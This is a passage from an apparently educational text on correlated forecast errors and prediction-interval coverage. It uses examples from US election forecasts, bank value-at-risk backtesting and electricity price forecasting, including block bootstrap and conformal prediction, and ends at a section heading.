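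State polls have overestimated the Democrat in three presidential elections in a row, so their shared errors may also be correlated from one election to the next. Three errors in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the average errors were only 0.1 and −0.6 points. Trump was on the ballot in all three presidential elections, and Pasek and colleagues consider it unclear whether the pattern will continue without him.

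Instead of just widening their intervals, forecasters could try to correct such an error, most simply by subtracting the previous election's average error from the current state polls. This would have reduced the error in 2020 and 2024, but in 2016 it would have increased it from 3.3 to 5.2 points. Over the six elections from 2004 to 2024, the typical error was 2.5 points without this correction and would have been 2.7 with it.

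### New information with correlated errors

A forecaster can allow for correlation in the polls and then lose the benefit by adding other data. On election night in 2016, the statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleague Kremp updated a poll-based forecast with estimates from early voting. The updated forecast put the probability of a Clinton victory close to 100%.

In *Election forecasting updating error*, Gelman explains that the model included correlations between the states' forecast errors, although these may have been too low. But it treated the errors in the early-vote estimates as independent. An analyst who estimates a final result from early votes has to guess how the remaining people will vote, and if that guess is wrong, it is likely to be wrong in many states at once.

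For example, suppose the polls give a candidate a 3-point lead with a standard deviation of 3, which implies an 84% chance of winning. Early votes in ten states also point to a 3-point lead, each with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors in the ten early-vote estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the early votes should raise the candidate's chance to about 92%. A forecaster who treats those errors as independent would get 99.5%.

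Even the 92% figure depends on the assumption that errors in the early votes and the polls are unrelated. Gelman writes that he and Kremp knew both sources could be flawed, but that the agreement between the sources gave them a false feeling of near-certainty.

### How strongly the states are correlated

Including some correlation isn't enough if it is too weak. Suppose there are 50 states of equal size, each with a forecast error whose standard deviation is 4 points, and a candidate leads by 3 points on average. By the formula for equally correlated errors from the fertility forecasts, the candidate's chance of winning the national vote depends on the correlation as follows:

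| Correlation between states | Standard deviation of the national error | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 points | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 points | 88% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 points | 80% |

As with countries, checking the intervals for single states would not reveal which correlation is right.

Before the 2020 election, FiveThirtyEight published 40,000 simulated results from its model. Gelman (2020), who had helped build a competing forecast for The Economist, used them to calculate the correlations between states in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had a correlation of 0.81, which he thought made sense, but neighbouring Pennsylvania and New Jersey had only 0.43. For Washington and Mississippi it was −0.42.

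Gelman considered 0.43 too low. New Jersey was a safe Democratic state, so a Trump victory there would suggest that the polls were wrong nationally, and Trump should then be the clear favourite in Pennsylvania, a swing state. But Trump won Pennsylvania in only 39% of the simulations in which he won New Jersey. The results in the two states were correlated in ordinary simulations, but less so in extreme ones.

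Because of the negative correlation between Washington and Mississippi, Trump won Mississippi in 90% of the simulations in which he lost Washington, but in only 31% of those in which he won it. Gelman objects that the correlation should reflect the reasons a forecast might be wrong, not how similar two states are. Washington and Mississippi have very different voters, but a late national swing or a common polling problem would probably make the forecasts for both wrong in the same direction.

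Nate Silver, who led FiveThirtyEight, replied that the correlations came from detailed data on voters and that Gelman's examples were "more debatable than wrong". The 2016 errors partly support Silver, because polls missed in opposite directions in Wisconsin and Nevada. Gelman accepts that polling errors can differ this way, but expects large surprises to be mostly national.

Low correlations can also make the intervals for single states too wide. Suppose a forecaster wants the national error in the 50-state example to have a standard deviation of 3 points. The error in each state must then have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points if the correlation is 0.8, or 4.7 points if it is 0.4. A candidate who trails by 10 points in a state has a 0.1% chance of winning it in the first case and a 1.6% chance in the second. Gelman suspected that this was why FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden a 2% chance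 in Alabama, which he thought too high.

### What one election can show about a probability

Forecasters whose favourite loses can point out that unlikely things happen. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) defends FiveThirtyEight by arguing that a forecaster who gives the favourite a 70% chance in ten elections should be wrong in three. Trump's victory was therefore compatible with FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Even a forecast that gave Clinton a 99% chance would not have strictly ruled it out.

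But one result can favour one forecast over another. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about four times the chance of winning that Wang's final forecast did, and about 29 times the chance that a 99% forecast for Clinton did. Someone who thought before the election that either FiveThirtyEight's forecast or a 99% forecast was right, and found the two equally believable, should have been about 97% confident in FiveThirtyEight's after Trump won. If the alternative had been Wang's 93% forecast, the figure would be 80%.

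A win for the favourite is much weaker evidence for one forecast over another. If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured Wang's 93% over FiveThirtyEight's 71% by a factor of only 1.3. In late October 2024, Split Ticket's *Temperature Check (10/26)* (2024) gave Kamala Harris a 53% chance, while FiveThirtyEight and Silver's new site gave Trump 53%. Trump won, but these forecasts were so close that the result was even weaker evidence.

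Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to test election forecasters properly. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. If the favourite's true chance of winning were always 89%, a forecaster who always said 89% would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than one who always said 85%.

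### Fifty states are far fewer than fifty tests

State results partly make up for this shortage, because each election provides 50 outcomes to compare with 50 intervals. Unlike the name of the winner, the state results show how large the errors were and whether they went in the same direction. In 2016 nearly all of Linzer's polling averages erred towards Clinton, with an average miss of 5 points, which is direct evidence of a shared error.

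They are much weaker evidence about whether the intervals have the right width. After the 2020 election, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, looked at the 95% intervals from their forecast for The Economist. Coverage was fairly good, but they attributed this to luck. If Biden had done slightly better, all 50 results would have been inside their intervals, and if he had done slightly worse, many would have been outside.

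For example, suppose all states share an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each has its own error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A correct 95% interval for each state is then ±6.6 points. In about two-thirds of elections, the shared error will be less than 3 points in either direction, and the expected share of state results within their intervals is at least 99%. In about one election in twenty, the shared error will exceed 6 points, and the expected share is 65% or less. Coverage averages 95% over many elections but will rarely be close to 95% in any one election.

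Grimmer and colleagues apply the formula for equally correlated errors to the share of states that a forecaster calls correctly. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, one election provides about as much information as two independent results. County and precinct results would add little information, because they are even more closely correlated.

Grimmer and colleagues also ran simulations in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right and elections repeated under identical conditions. Using state probabilities, it took 21 elections, or 84 years, to distinguish this perfect forecast reliably from The Economist's. Using the squared error in the forecast of electoral votes, it took 302 elections. State results therefore speed up the test considerably, but 84 years is still far too long to wait, and polling methods would change many times in between. (Banks, which forecast their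 losses every trading day, can use formal coverage tests after a year or so.)

Some forecasters concluded from 2016 that they should stop publishing probabilities. The forecaster behind HuffPost's 98% estimate wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the general public was "at best a disservice". Wang preferred to report a lead of two points, plus or minus two. This format makes the uncertainty easier to see, but the forecaster still has to decide how large a shared error to allow for.

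## Bank loss limits and misses that come in clusters

A presidential election tests a forecaster once every four years, but a bank can test its forecasts about 250 times a year. On each trading day, large banks calculate their value-at-risk, a loss that they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. If a bank's limit is $50 million, it should lose more than that on two or three days a year. Value-at-risk is therefore a one-sided 99% prediction interval for the next day's result, and a day with a larger loss is a miss. (Banks call it an exception or a breach.)

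Many misses come close together, because the sizes of daily gains and losses are correlated even when their directions are not.

### Correlation in the size of errors

Knowing that share prices fell today barely helps to predict whether they will rise or fall tomorrow. But large moves tend to follow large moves, whether up or down. An autocorrelation plot of daily returns usually shows little correlation, while a plot of squared returns shows correlation that can last for weeks. The usual checks on residuals miss this unless the forecaster also applies them to the squared residuals.

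Suppose a bank's daily results are normally distributed around zero. The market is calm on nine days out of ten, and the rest fall in turbulent spells, when the standard deviation doubles. If the bank sets a constant loss limit of 2.83 calm-day standard deviations, losses will exceed it on 1% of days overall, as intended. But these misses will occur about once every 420 days in calm markets and once every 13 days in turbulent ones. In a turbulent spell of five weeks, the bank would have about two misses, when it expects an average of 0.25.

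So the average coverage is right, but the conditional coverage is wrong. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature tested only average coverage and assumed a constant error variance even when this was clearly false. Clements (2005), in *Interval Forecasts*, adds that when the variance changes over time, the size of past errors may be a poor guide to current uncertainty.

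### Testing the miss rate

Kupiec's test, from 1995, asks whether the overall miss rate is compatible with the nominal one. If there are m misses in n days, the measured miss rate is q = m/n. For a nominal miss rate p, the test statistic is

LR(coverage) = 2 × [m × ln(q/p) + (n − m) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

This is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the observed rate fits the data than the nominal rate does. If the limit is right and misses are independent, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

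A bank with five misses in 250 days has twice the expected number. The statistic is 2 × [5 × ln 2 + 245 × ln(0.98/0.99)] = 1.96, with a p-value of 0.16, so the test does not reject the limit. The test has little power with only a year of data. If a bank's true miss rate were 2% instead of 1%, it would reject the limit only about 24% of the time.

### Testing the order of the misses

The Kupiec statistic depends only on the number of misses, so it is the same whether they are months apart or on successive days. Christoffersen's independence test compares the miss rate on days that follow a miss with the rate on days that follow no miss. It needs four counts:

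- n00: no miss, followed by no miss
- n01: no miss, followed by a miss
- n10: a miss, followed by no miss
- n11: a miss, followed by another miss

The miss rate after a day without a miss is a = n01/(n00 + n01), and the rate after a miss is b = n11/(n10 + n11). The overall rate is q, here calculated without the first day because it has no predecessor. The statistic is

LR(independence) = 2 × [n00 × ln(1 − a) + n01 × ln a + n10 × ln(1 − b) + n11 × ln b − (n00 + n10) × ln(1 − q) − (n01 + n11) × ln q]

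where 0 × ln 0 counts as zero. The threshold is again 3.84. The sum of the two statistics gives a joint test of conditional coverage, with a threshold of 5.99 because it has two degrees of freedom.

Here are the results for two banks that each have five misses in 250 days. One has them scattered through the year, and the other has four in a row and one on its own:

| | Scattered | Four in a row |
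|---|---|---|
| n00, n01, n10, n11 | 239, 5, 5, 0 | 242, 2, 2, 3 |
| Miss rate after a miss | 0% | 60% |
| Miss rate after no miss | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| LR(coverage) | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| LR(independence) | 0.20 | 19.05 |
| LR(conditional coverage) | 2.16 | 21.01 |

Both banks pass Kupiec's test, but the second clearly fails the other two.

The independence test compares only neighbouring days. If the second bank's four misses had fallen on alternate days within eight days, its counts would be the same as for scattered misses, and it would pass. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) therefore also uses a test by Christoffersen and Pelletier based on the number of days between misses. If misses are independent, the chance of a new one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. Clustered misses produce many short gaps and a few very long ones.

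### Overlapping forecasts and the margin of error

As with growth forecasts over decades, overlapping forecasts provide fewer independent tests than there are forecasts. Suppose that each day a bank forecasts its loss over the next five days. Forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday share four days, so one bad day can cause several misses. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that even ideal forecasts h steps ahead can have misses that are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart.

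The usual binomial formula gives the measured miss rate a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is correct only if misses are independent. If they are correlated, the variance is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by the same factor as for any average of autocorrelated values, 1 + 2 × the sum from k = 1 to h − 1 of (1 − k/n) × r_k, where r_k is now the correlation between misses k days apart.

For normally distributed and independent daily results, the correlations for a five-day limit with a nominal miss rate of 5% are:

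| Days between forecasts | Correlation between errors | Correlation between misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

With 250 forecasts, the factor is 2.88, so the 95% margin of error for the measured miss rate is ±4.6 percentage points. The binomial formula gives only ±2.7. A measured miss rate of 9% is within the correct margin, though it would look like clear evidence against the limit under the binomial formula. For ten-day losses, the correct margin is ±6.3 points, and the 250 forecasts provide about as much information as 46 independent ones.

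An evaluator could use only every fifth forecast, which makes the misses independent but leaves just 50 forecasts. All 250 carry about as much information as 87 independent ones, so it is better to keep them and correct the variance. Broecker (2018), in *Towards a framework for statistical evaluation of forecast performance under serial dependence*, warns that assuming independence can make a performance assessment seriously overoptimistic, and points out that evaluators can sometimes infer from the forecasts themselves how the scores should be correlated.

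One-day forecasts don't overlap, but their misses can still be correlated if volatility changes. Suppose turbulent spells last 25 days on average in the example with calm and turbulent markets. Misses on neighbouring days then have a correlation of only 0.05, but the correlation fades so slowly as the days get further apart that the yearly number of misses has a standard deviation of about 2.8, compared with 1.6 if misses were independent. A bank could easily have no misses one year and six the next with the same limit. Jarman and Smith (2012) give a similar warning for forecasts of physical systems in *Misleading estimates of forecast quality*, using a chaotic series to show that measures of forecast skill can mislead even without linear autocorrelation when successive forecasts are not independent.

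### The probability integral transform

Counting misses uses very little of the information in a forecast, because a loss just inside the limit counts the same as a large profit. If a bank forecasts the whole distribution of its results, it can instead calculate for each day the probability that the forecast gave to a result at or below the actual one. This probability is called the probability integral transform, or PIT. A result at the forecast median has a PIT of 0.5, and a loss at the 99% limit has a PIT of 0.01.

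If the forecast distributions are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means too many results fall in the tails, usually because the distributions are too narrow. For example, if errors are normal and their true standard deviation is 1.5 times the stated one, 39% of PIT values will be below 0.1 or above 0.9, instead of 20%. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased.

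PIT values from one-day forecasts should be independent as well as uniform, and a flat histogram shows only that they are uniform. Suppose the bank in the example with calm and turbulent markets uses the same forecast distribution every day and gets its average shape exactly right. The histogram over many years will be flat, but 49% of PIT values will be below 0.1 or above 0.9 in turbulent spells, compared with 17% in calm markets. The U shape from turbulent spells and the hump from calm markets cancel out in the combined histogram.

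The autocorrelation of the PIT values would not reveal this either, because an extreme value is equally likely to be followed by a very low or a very high one. The forecaster also has to check the squared distances from 0.5, which stay large for days during a turbulent spell. For forecasts h steps ahead, some correlation between values up to h − 1 steps apart is normal, as it is for misses.

### Six US banks around the 1998 crisis

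Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), provided the first direct evidence on the limits banks actually used. They compared daily results with 99% limits at six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. This period included the turmoil of August to October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed.

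| Bank | Days | Misses | Misses in Aug–Oct 1998 | p-value, coverage | p-value, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 581 | 6 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 585 | 3 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 573 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | 746 | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 586 | 3 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

The banks had 16 misses, compared with about 36 expected. Their overall miss rate was 0.4%, so by this measure the limits were too cautious. But 14 of the 16 misses fell in the three months of turmoil, when the miss rate was 3.6%. The rate was 0.06% the rest of the time.

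Bank 2 had almost exactly the expected number of misses but failed the independence test. Bank 1's three misses all fell in the same three months, but it passed because none were on consecutive days.

Part of the caution came from the way banks calculated their results and limits. Reported profits included fees, which the limits left out. Some banks also added up separate limits for currencies, interest rates and other businesses, which amounts to assuming that they all have their worst days together. Supervisors penalized banks for too many misses but not for too few, which gave banks another reason to set high limits.

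When Berkowitz and O'Brien removed this caution by subtracting each bank's average profit from its daily results, the average miss rate rose to about 1%, but the clustering got worse because more misses fell in the turbulent months. The misses were also large. At bank 6, losses on the three days exceeded the limit by an average of nearly six standard deviations of its daily results.

### The financial crisis of 2007–2008

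O'Brien and Szerszen repeated the exercise with five large US banks and data from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five missed at a rate not significantly different from 1%. But the independence test strongly rejected the limits of all five, because almost every miss came after May 2007.

Three of the banks used historical simulation, the most common method. A bank using this method applies each day's market movements from the last few years to its current positions, and sets the limit at the loss exceeded on 1% of those days. With 500 days of history, this is roughly the fifth-worst loss. The order of the days makes no difference, so a turbulent week two years ago counts as much as one that has just ended. In a new crisis, the limit rises only as new losses enter the worst 1%. The five banks used an average of about three years of history and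 typically added new data a month late.

### Limits that follow recent volatility

The usual remedy is to forecast the variance itself. GARCH, the standard model for this, calculates tomorrow's variance from today's variance and today's squared error:

variance(t+1) = ω + α × error(t)² + β × variance(t)

Here ω is a constant, α sets how strongly the latest error affects the forecast, and β sets how slowly the effect of earlier errors fades. With normally distributed errors, the 99% limit is 2.33 times the forecast standard deviation, minus the expected profit.

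Returns often have wider tails than the normal distribution, even after allowing for changing volatility. Filtered historical simulation deals with this in three steps:

1. Divide each past error by the standard deviation that the GARCH model gave for that day.
2. Multiply the results by the standard deviation forecast for tomorrow.
3. Set the limit at the loss exceeded by 1% of these rescaled errors.

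A moderate loss on a calm day in the past can therefore become a very large one in a turbulent market.

O'Brien and Szerszen estimated both kinds of limit from each bank's past results, without any information about its current positions. These are the miss rates during the crisis, when 1% would have been correct:

| Bank | Bank's own limit | GARCH, normal errors | Filtered historical simulation |
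|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

The main benefit was that misses clustered less. The independence test rejected the GARCH limits for only one bank and the filtered limits for none. Miss rates improved much less. They fell sharply at banks 2 and 4, whose own limits had hardly responded to the crisis, but at the other three banks the GARCH limits were only slightly better on average.

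GARCH limits also overshot after single large losses, because a one-day shock raised the forecast for days afterwards, even if the market had already calmed down. O'Brien and Szerszen suggest limiting how strongly the forecast responds to extreme days, but this would also weaken the response when a large loss is the start of a crisis.

### Sudden breaks

A limit based on past volatility rises only after the first large loss. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) estimates α at 0.29 and β at 0.59 from a year of market data up to 6 March 2020. With these values, in a market with a usual standard deviation of 1, the limit is still 2.33 on the day of a loss of 4, so that loss is a miss. The limit then rises to about 5.4 for the following day.

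The model's parameters can change in a crisis too. Three weeks later, Abboud and colleagues' estimate of α had risen to 0.39, which would have put the limit after a loss of 4 at about 6.2. The earlier estimate was based on calmer markets, so it made the limit respond too weakly to losses.

In the first quarter of 2020, nine systemically important US banks had 57 misses, an average of 6.3 each, when correct limits would have produced about 0.6 each. To see whether better models would have helped, Abboud and colleagues tested several on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. GARCH had six misses with parameters updated every day, nine with parameters fixed in 2019, and 11 with data a week old. Historical simulation also had nine.

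They conclude that the misses were caused mainly by the unusual market, not the banks' models. That is fair as a comparison between models, though the banks' usual caution probably reduced their number of misses. The limits still weren't well calibrated, since even the best model missed about ten times as often as expected.

Berkowitz and O'Brien had found the same weakness. Their GARCH limits were lower than the banks' own limits at five of the six banks, and had a nearly correct miss rate of 1.2% over the whole period. But 20 of the 43 misses fell between August and October 1998. Berkowitz and O'Brien attribute this clustering to shifts between calm and turbulent regimes, which a standard GARCH model cannot capture.

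Clustered misses still occur with newer models. *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) tests 95% limits for the S&P 500 share index from 2020 to 2024. A model with a slowly changing variance had misses on 6.0% of days, passing Kupiec's test (p = 0.13) but failing the independence test (p = 0.04). A GARCH model's misses did not cluster significantly, but they occurred on 10.3% of days. A neural network passed both tests.

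*Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) tests neural networks designed for returns with heavy tails. All of them had clustered misses at the 99% level, with p-values of 0.02 or less, although most showed little sign of clustering at the 95% level. The paper describes their conservative 99% limits as a useful safety margin. The experience of 1998 suggests that such a margin protects less than the average miss rate implies, because most of it occurs on days when it isn't needed.

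### Supervisors count misses

US supervisors require banks to hold capital in proportion to their loss limits, and the multiplier depends on the number of misses in the last 250 days. The multiplier is 3 for up to four misses and 3.4 for five, and it rises to 4 for ten or more. The two banks in the 250-day example would both get 3.4. As *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out, neither Kupiec's test nor this kind of count responds to clustering, although several days of unexpected losses in a row can quickly use up a bank's capital.

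If a rule penalized clusters, banks would need more capital in the middle of a crisis and might have to sell assets into a falling market. The existing rule already has this effect to some extent. In 2020 it would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion, according to Abboud and colleagues, but regulators decided not to count misses between 6 and 27 March. Limits that follow volatility closely have a similar drawback, since the capital requirement rises with the limit.

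Misses have continued to cluster since then. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* gives quarterly totals for about three dozen banks in the United States, which together would have about 22 misses a quarter if their limits were correct. The total was never above seven from mid-2020 to September 2021, then ranged from 10 to 30 over the next six quarters. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that JP Morgan's multiplier rose to 3.5 in 2025, during the turmoil over US tariffs, after misses in three successive quarters.

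*Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* (Walker, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs was hit hardest in the first quarter of 2026, and that JP Morgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had misses. *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026) reports that misses at US banks more than doubled in the volatile third quarter.

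## Electricity forecasts and intervals built from past errors

Errors in electricity forecasts are correlated both within a day and from one day to the next. When the wind drops unexpectedly, prices are higher than forecast in most hours of that day, and when a heatwave lasts longer than expected, demand can exceed the forecasts for a week. Most of the remedies tried on electricity build intervals directly from the errors of past forecasts, so they don't need a full model of those errors.

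### Twenty-four correct intervals and a wrong total

In the German and Spanish day-ahead markets, traders bid around noon for electricity in each of the next day's 24 hours, so a forecaster must forecast 24 prices at once. Suppose the forecast interval for each hour is correct, and the errors in any two hours have a correlation of 0.5. To forecast a quantity that depends on several hours, the forecaster simulates many possible days but draws each hour's error independently.

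A factory that uses the same amount of electricity every hour pays the sum of the 24 prices. The variance of that sum is 300 times the variance for one hour by the formula for equally correlated errors, but 24 times in the simulation. The nominal 95% interval for the factory's bill therefore covers about 42% of outcomes. A forecast of total daily demand has the same problem, because it is also a sum.

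For a battery, ignoring the correlation makes the profit interval too wide. The owner charges the battery in a cheap hour and discharges it in an expensive one, so the profit depends on the difference between two prices. Positively correlated errors partly cancel in that difference. The simulation gives the difference twice the correct variance, so the 95% interval is 41% too wide and covers 99.4% of outcomes.

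Hirsch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets*, warn that battery studies that ignore the dependence between hours might be too optimistic. One reason is that treating errors as independent exaggerates the gap between the cheapest and most expensive hours. If prices differed only because of errors, the average gap in this example would be 41% too large, and a battery owner who picked the best two hours in each simulated day would expect too much profit.

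### Resampling whole days

The simplest repair is to keep the 24 errors of each past day together:

1. For each past day, subtract the 24 forecast prices from the actual ones.
2. Add the 24 errors of one past day to tomorrow's 24 forecasts. This gives one possible version of tomorrow.
3. Do the same with every other past day.
4. Calculate the battery's profit in each version, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

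A day when the wind dropped contributes all its high errors together, so the simulated hours have realistic correlations. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate the correlation for each of the 276 pairs of hours.

Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, compared whole-day resampling with independent hours on German and Spanish prices from 2022 to 2024. For the independent version, they estimated 99 percentiles of the price separately for each hour and then allowed every combination. These are the coverage rates of nominal 95% intervals, with the profits averaged over all 276 pairs of charging and discharging hours:

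| Method | Prices, Germany | Prices, Spain | Profits, Germany | Profits, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles for each hour, hours independent | 93.4% | 93.5% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Whole days, in-sample errors | 92.6% | 93.3% | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| Whole days, out-of-sample errors | 94.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Whole days, repeated random splits | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.7% |

When past errors were drawn independently for each hour, the price intervals were slightly too narrow and the profit intervals were clearly too wide. If the errors were normally distributed, this would imply a typical correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 between hours. When errors were drawn a whole day at a time, the coverage for profits stayed within about a percentage point of the coverage for prices.

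Weron and Maciejowska confirmed that independent draws misrepresent the day, but by making intervals too wide. They did not test a sum, such as the factory's bill.

### Why in-sample errors understate the risk

Keeping days together still leaves intervals too narrow if the residuals are smaller than the errors on new days. The price model for each hour has 17 coefficients, which Weron and Maciejowska fitted to 364 days. Fitting them lowers the average squared residual by about 17/364, or 5%, and mistakes in the coefficients raise the average squared error on a new day by about as much. Errors on new days are therefore typically 5% larger than the residuals, which lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 94%.

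Actual coverage for prices was even lower, at 92.6% and 93.3%. The rest of the shortfall may come from changes in the market, since this period included the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The third row of the table uses genuine forecast errors from the last 182 days. These are more realistic, but the forecaster has to fit the model on only half a year of data, and each limit of a 95% interval depends on only four or five extreme days. For the fourth row, Weron and Maciejowska randomly assigned half of the year's days to fitting and used the other half for errors. They repeated this many times, so every day of the year could serve both purposes. The model sometimes uses later days to predict earlier ones, which a real forecaster can't do, but this didn't noticeably harm coverage.

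Weron and Maciejowska also simulated a battery owner who pays €40 per megawatt-hour in operating costs and stays out of the market when a loss is too likely. In Germany, the version that treated hours as independent earned 80.1% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, compared with 84.3% for the random splits. They see this as evidence for modelling the dependence between hours. But resampling whole days of out-of-sample errors, which preserves that dependence, also earned only 80.1%, so dependence can't be the whole explanation. They also chose the acceptable risk of loss for each method in hindsight to maximize profit.

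The alternative to resampling is to model the correlation, as Hirsch and Ziel did for the German intraday market, where traders can buy and sell electricity for different hours until shortly before delivery. They used a copula, a function that combines separate distributions for the individual hours into one joint distribution. The copula gave significantly better forecasts than treating the hours separately, but letting the correlation change over time added little. That is encouraging for whole-day resampling, which assumes that the pattern of correlation stays constant.

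### Past errors at each horizon

Whole-day resampling treats successive days as independent. If errors in daily demand follow an AR(1) model with φ = 0.6, a 95% interval for the weekly total built by drawing each day separately covers only about 75% of outcomes.

One solution is to measure how large the errors have been at the horizon of interest. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, study the following procedure, here for an 80% interval ten steps ahead:

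1. Fit the model to the first 30 observations, forecast ten steps ahead and record the error.
2. Move the 30-observation window forward by one step and repeat until the end of the record.
3. Add the 10th and 90th percentiles of these errors to the current ten-step forecast.

The error in a forecast made ten steps ahead already includes the effects of every source of error over those steps, such as correlated shocks, poorly estimated parameters and a badly chosen model, so the forecaster doesn't need a formula for how one-step errors accumulate. For a weekly total, the forecaster can record the errors in past forecasts of weekly totals.

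Lee and Scholtes prove that if the series is stationary, coverage approaches the nominal level as the record gets longer, whatever forecasting model is used and even if the errors are correlated. The window must have a fixed length, because a growing window would mix errors from early, poorly fitted models with those from later, better ones.

They also simulated normally distributed series of 120 observations. These are the coverage rates of nominal 80% intervals ten steps ahead:

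| True series | Forecaster's model | Standard formula | Past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | AR(1) | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | Random walk | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 67.5% | 71.2% |

Building intervals from past errors mainly protects against choosing the wrong model. When the model was right, these intervals did no better than those from the formula, and coverage stayed below 80% in all three cases. A record of 120 observations gives 81 ten-step errors, but they overlap so much that they span only about nine separate ten-step periods.

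Lee and Scholtes tested the method on nine exchange rates, not on electricity. Coverage was nearly the same whether they forecast with an AR(1) model or a random walk. Electricity prices and demand have strong daily, weekly and yearly cycles, which a forecaster would have to remove first to make the series roughly stationary.

The main drawback is that the interval is practically the same width after a calm week as after a turbulent one, so misses can still cluster. Christoffersen's test for conditional coverage rejected the intervals for a few of the exchange rates.

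### Drawing blocks instead of single errors

The bootstrap is another way to reuse past errors. In the ordinary bootstrap, the forecaster simulates the future by drawing past residuals one at a time, at random and with replacement, which destroys any correlation between successive errors. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive residuals instead, such as those from days 20 to 26 followed by those from days 141 to 147. Each block keeps its residuals in their original order, so the correlation breaks only where two blocks meet.

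Whole-day resampling is a block bootstrap in which each block is 24 hours long and starts at midnight. It loses the correlation between errors on either side of midnight. Blocks of seven days would give about the right variance for a weekly total.

For totals over longer periods, the blocks have to be much longer than the correlation lasts. With φ = 0.6, a 95% interval for the total over a long period covers about 67% of outcomes if the forecaster draws past errors one day at a time, 89% with blocks of five days, 92% with blocks of ten and 94% with blocks of 20. But a year of data contains only 18 separate blocks of 20 days, so the simulated futures become repetitive.

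Forecasters can also use blocks of residuals to build artificial versions of the past record and refit the model to each one, so that the intervals include uncertainty about the model's coefficients. The model can be simple, even an AR(1) model for a series with a more complicated pattern, because the blocks preserve the correlation that the model misses. But a randomly drawn block has no connection to the latest residual. If today's forecast was far too low for a reason the model doesn't capture, the simulated errors for tomorrow won't reflect that.

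### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also builds intervals from past errors, but adds a guarantee about coverage. In its most common form, split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits the model to one part of the data and sets aside another part, the calibration set, to measure errors. Suppose a grid operator wants an 80% interval for tomorrow's demand and has nine calibration days:

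1. Calculate the size of the error on each calibration day, ignoring its sign. In order, the errors are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 110 and 170 megawatts.
2. Add one to the number of days and multiply by the nominal level, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. (If the result isn't a whole number, round it up.)
3. Take the eighth-smallest error, 110 megawatts.
4. Put this distance on both sides of the forecast. If the forecast is 2,000 megawatts, the interval is 1,890 to 2,110.

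The guarantee comes from ranking tomorrow's error among the nine already known. If it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, there is an 80% chance that it is among the eight smallest and that tomorrow's demand therefore falls inside the interval. The argument works whether the forecasting model is good or bad, and the errors don't have to be normally distributed.

The guarantee requires the ten errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent errors from one distribution are exchangeable. So are errors with the same correlation between every pair, so correlation alone doesn't invalidate the guarantee. But errors in a time series aren't exchangeable when tomorrow's error resembles today's more than last month's. If the last three calibration days had the three largest errors because a heatwave had begun, tomorrow's error will probably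 be large too, and the chance of a miss is well above 20%.

### How much dependence costs on average

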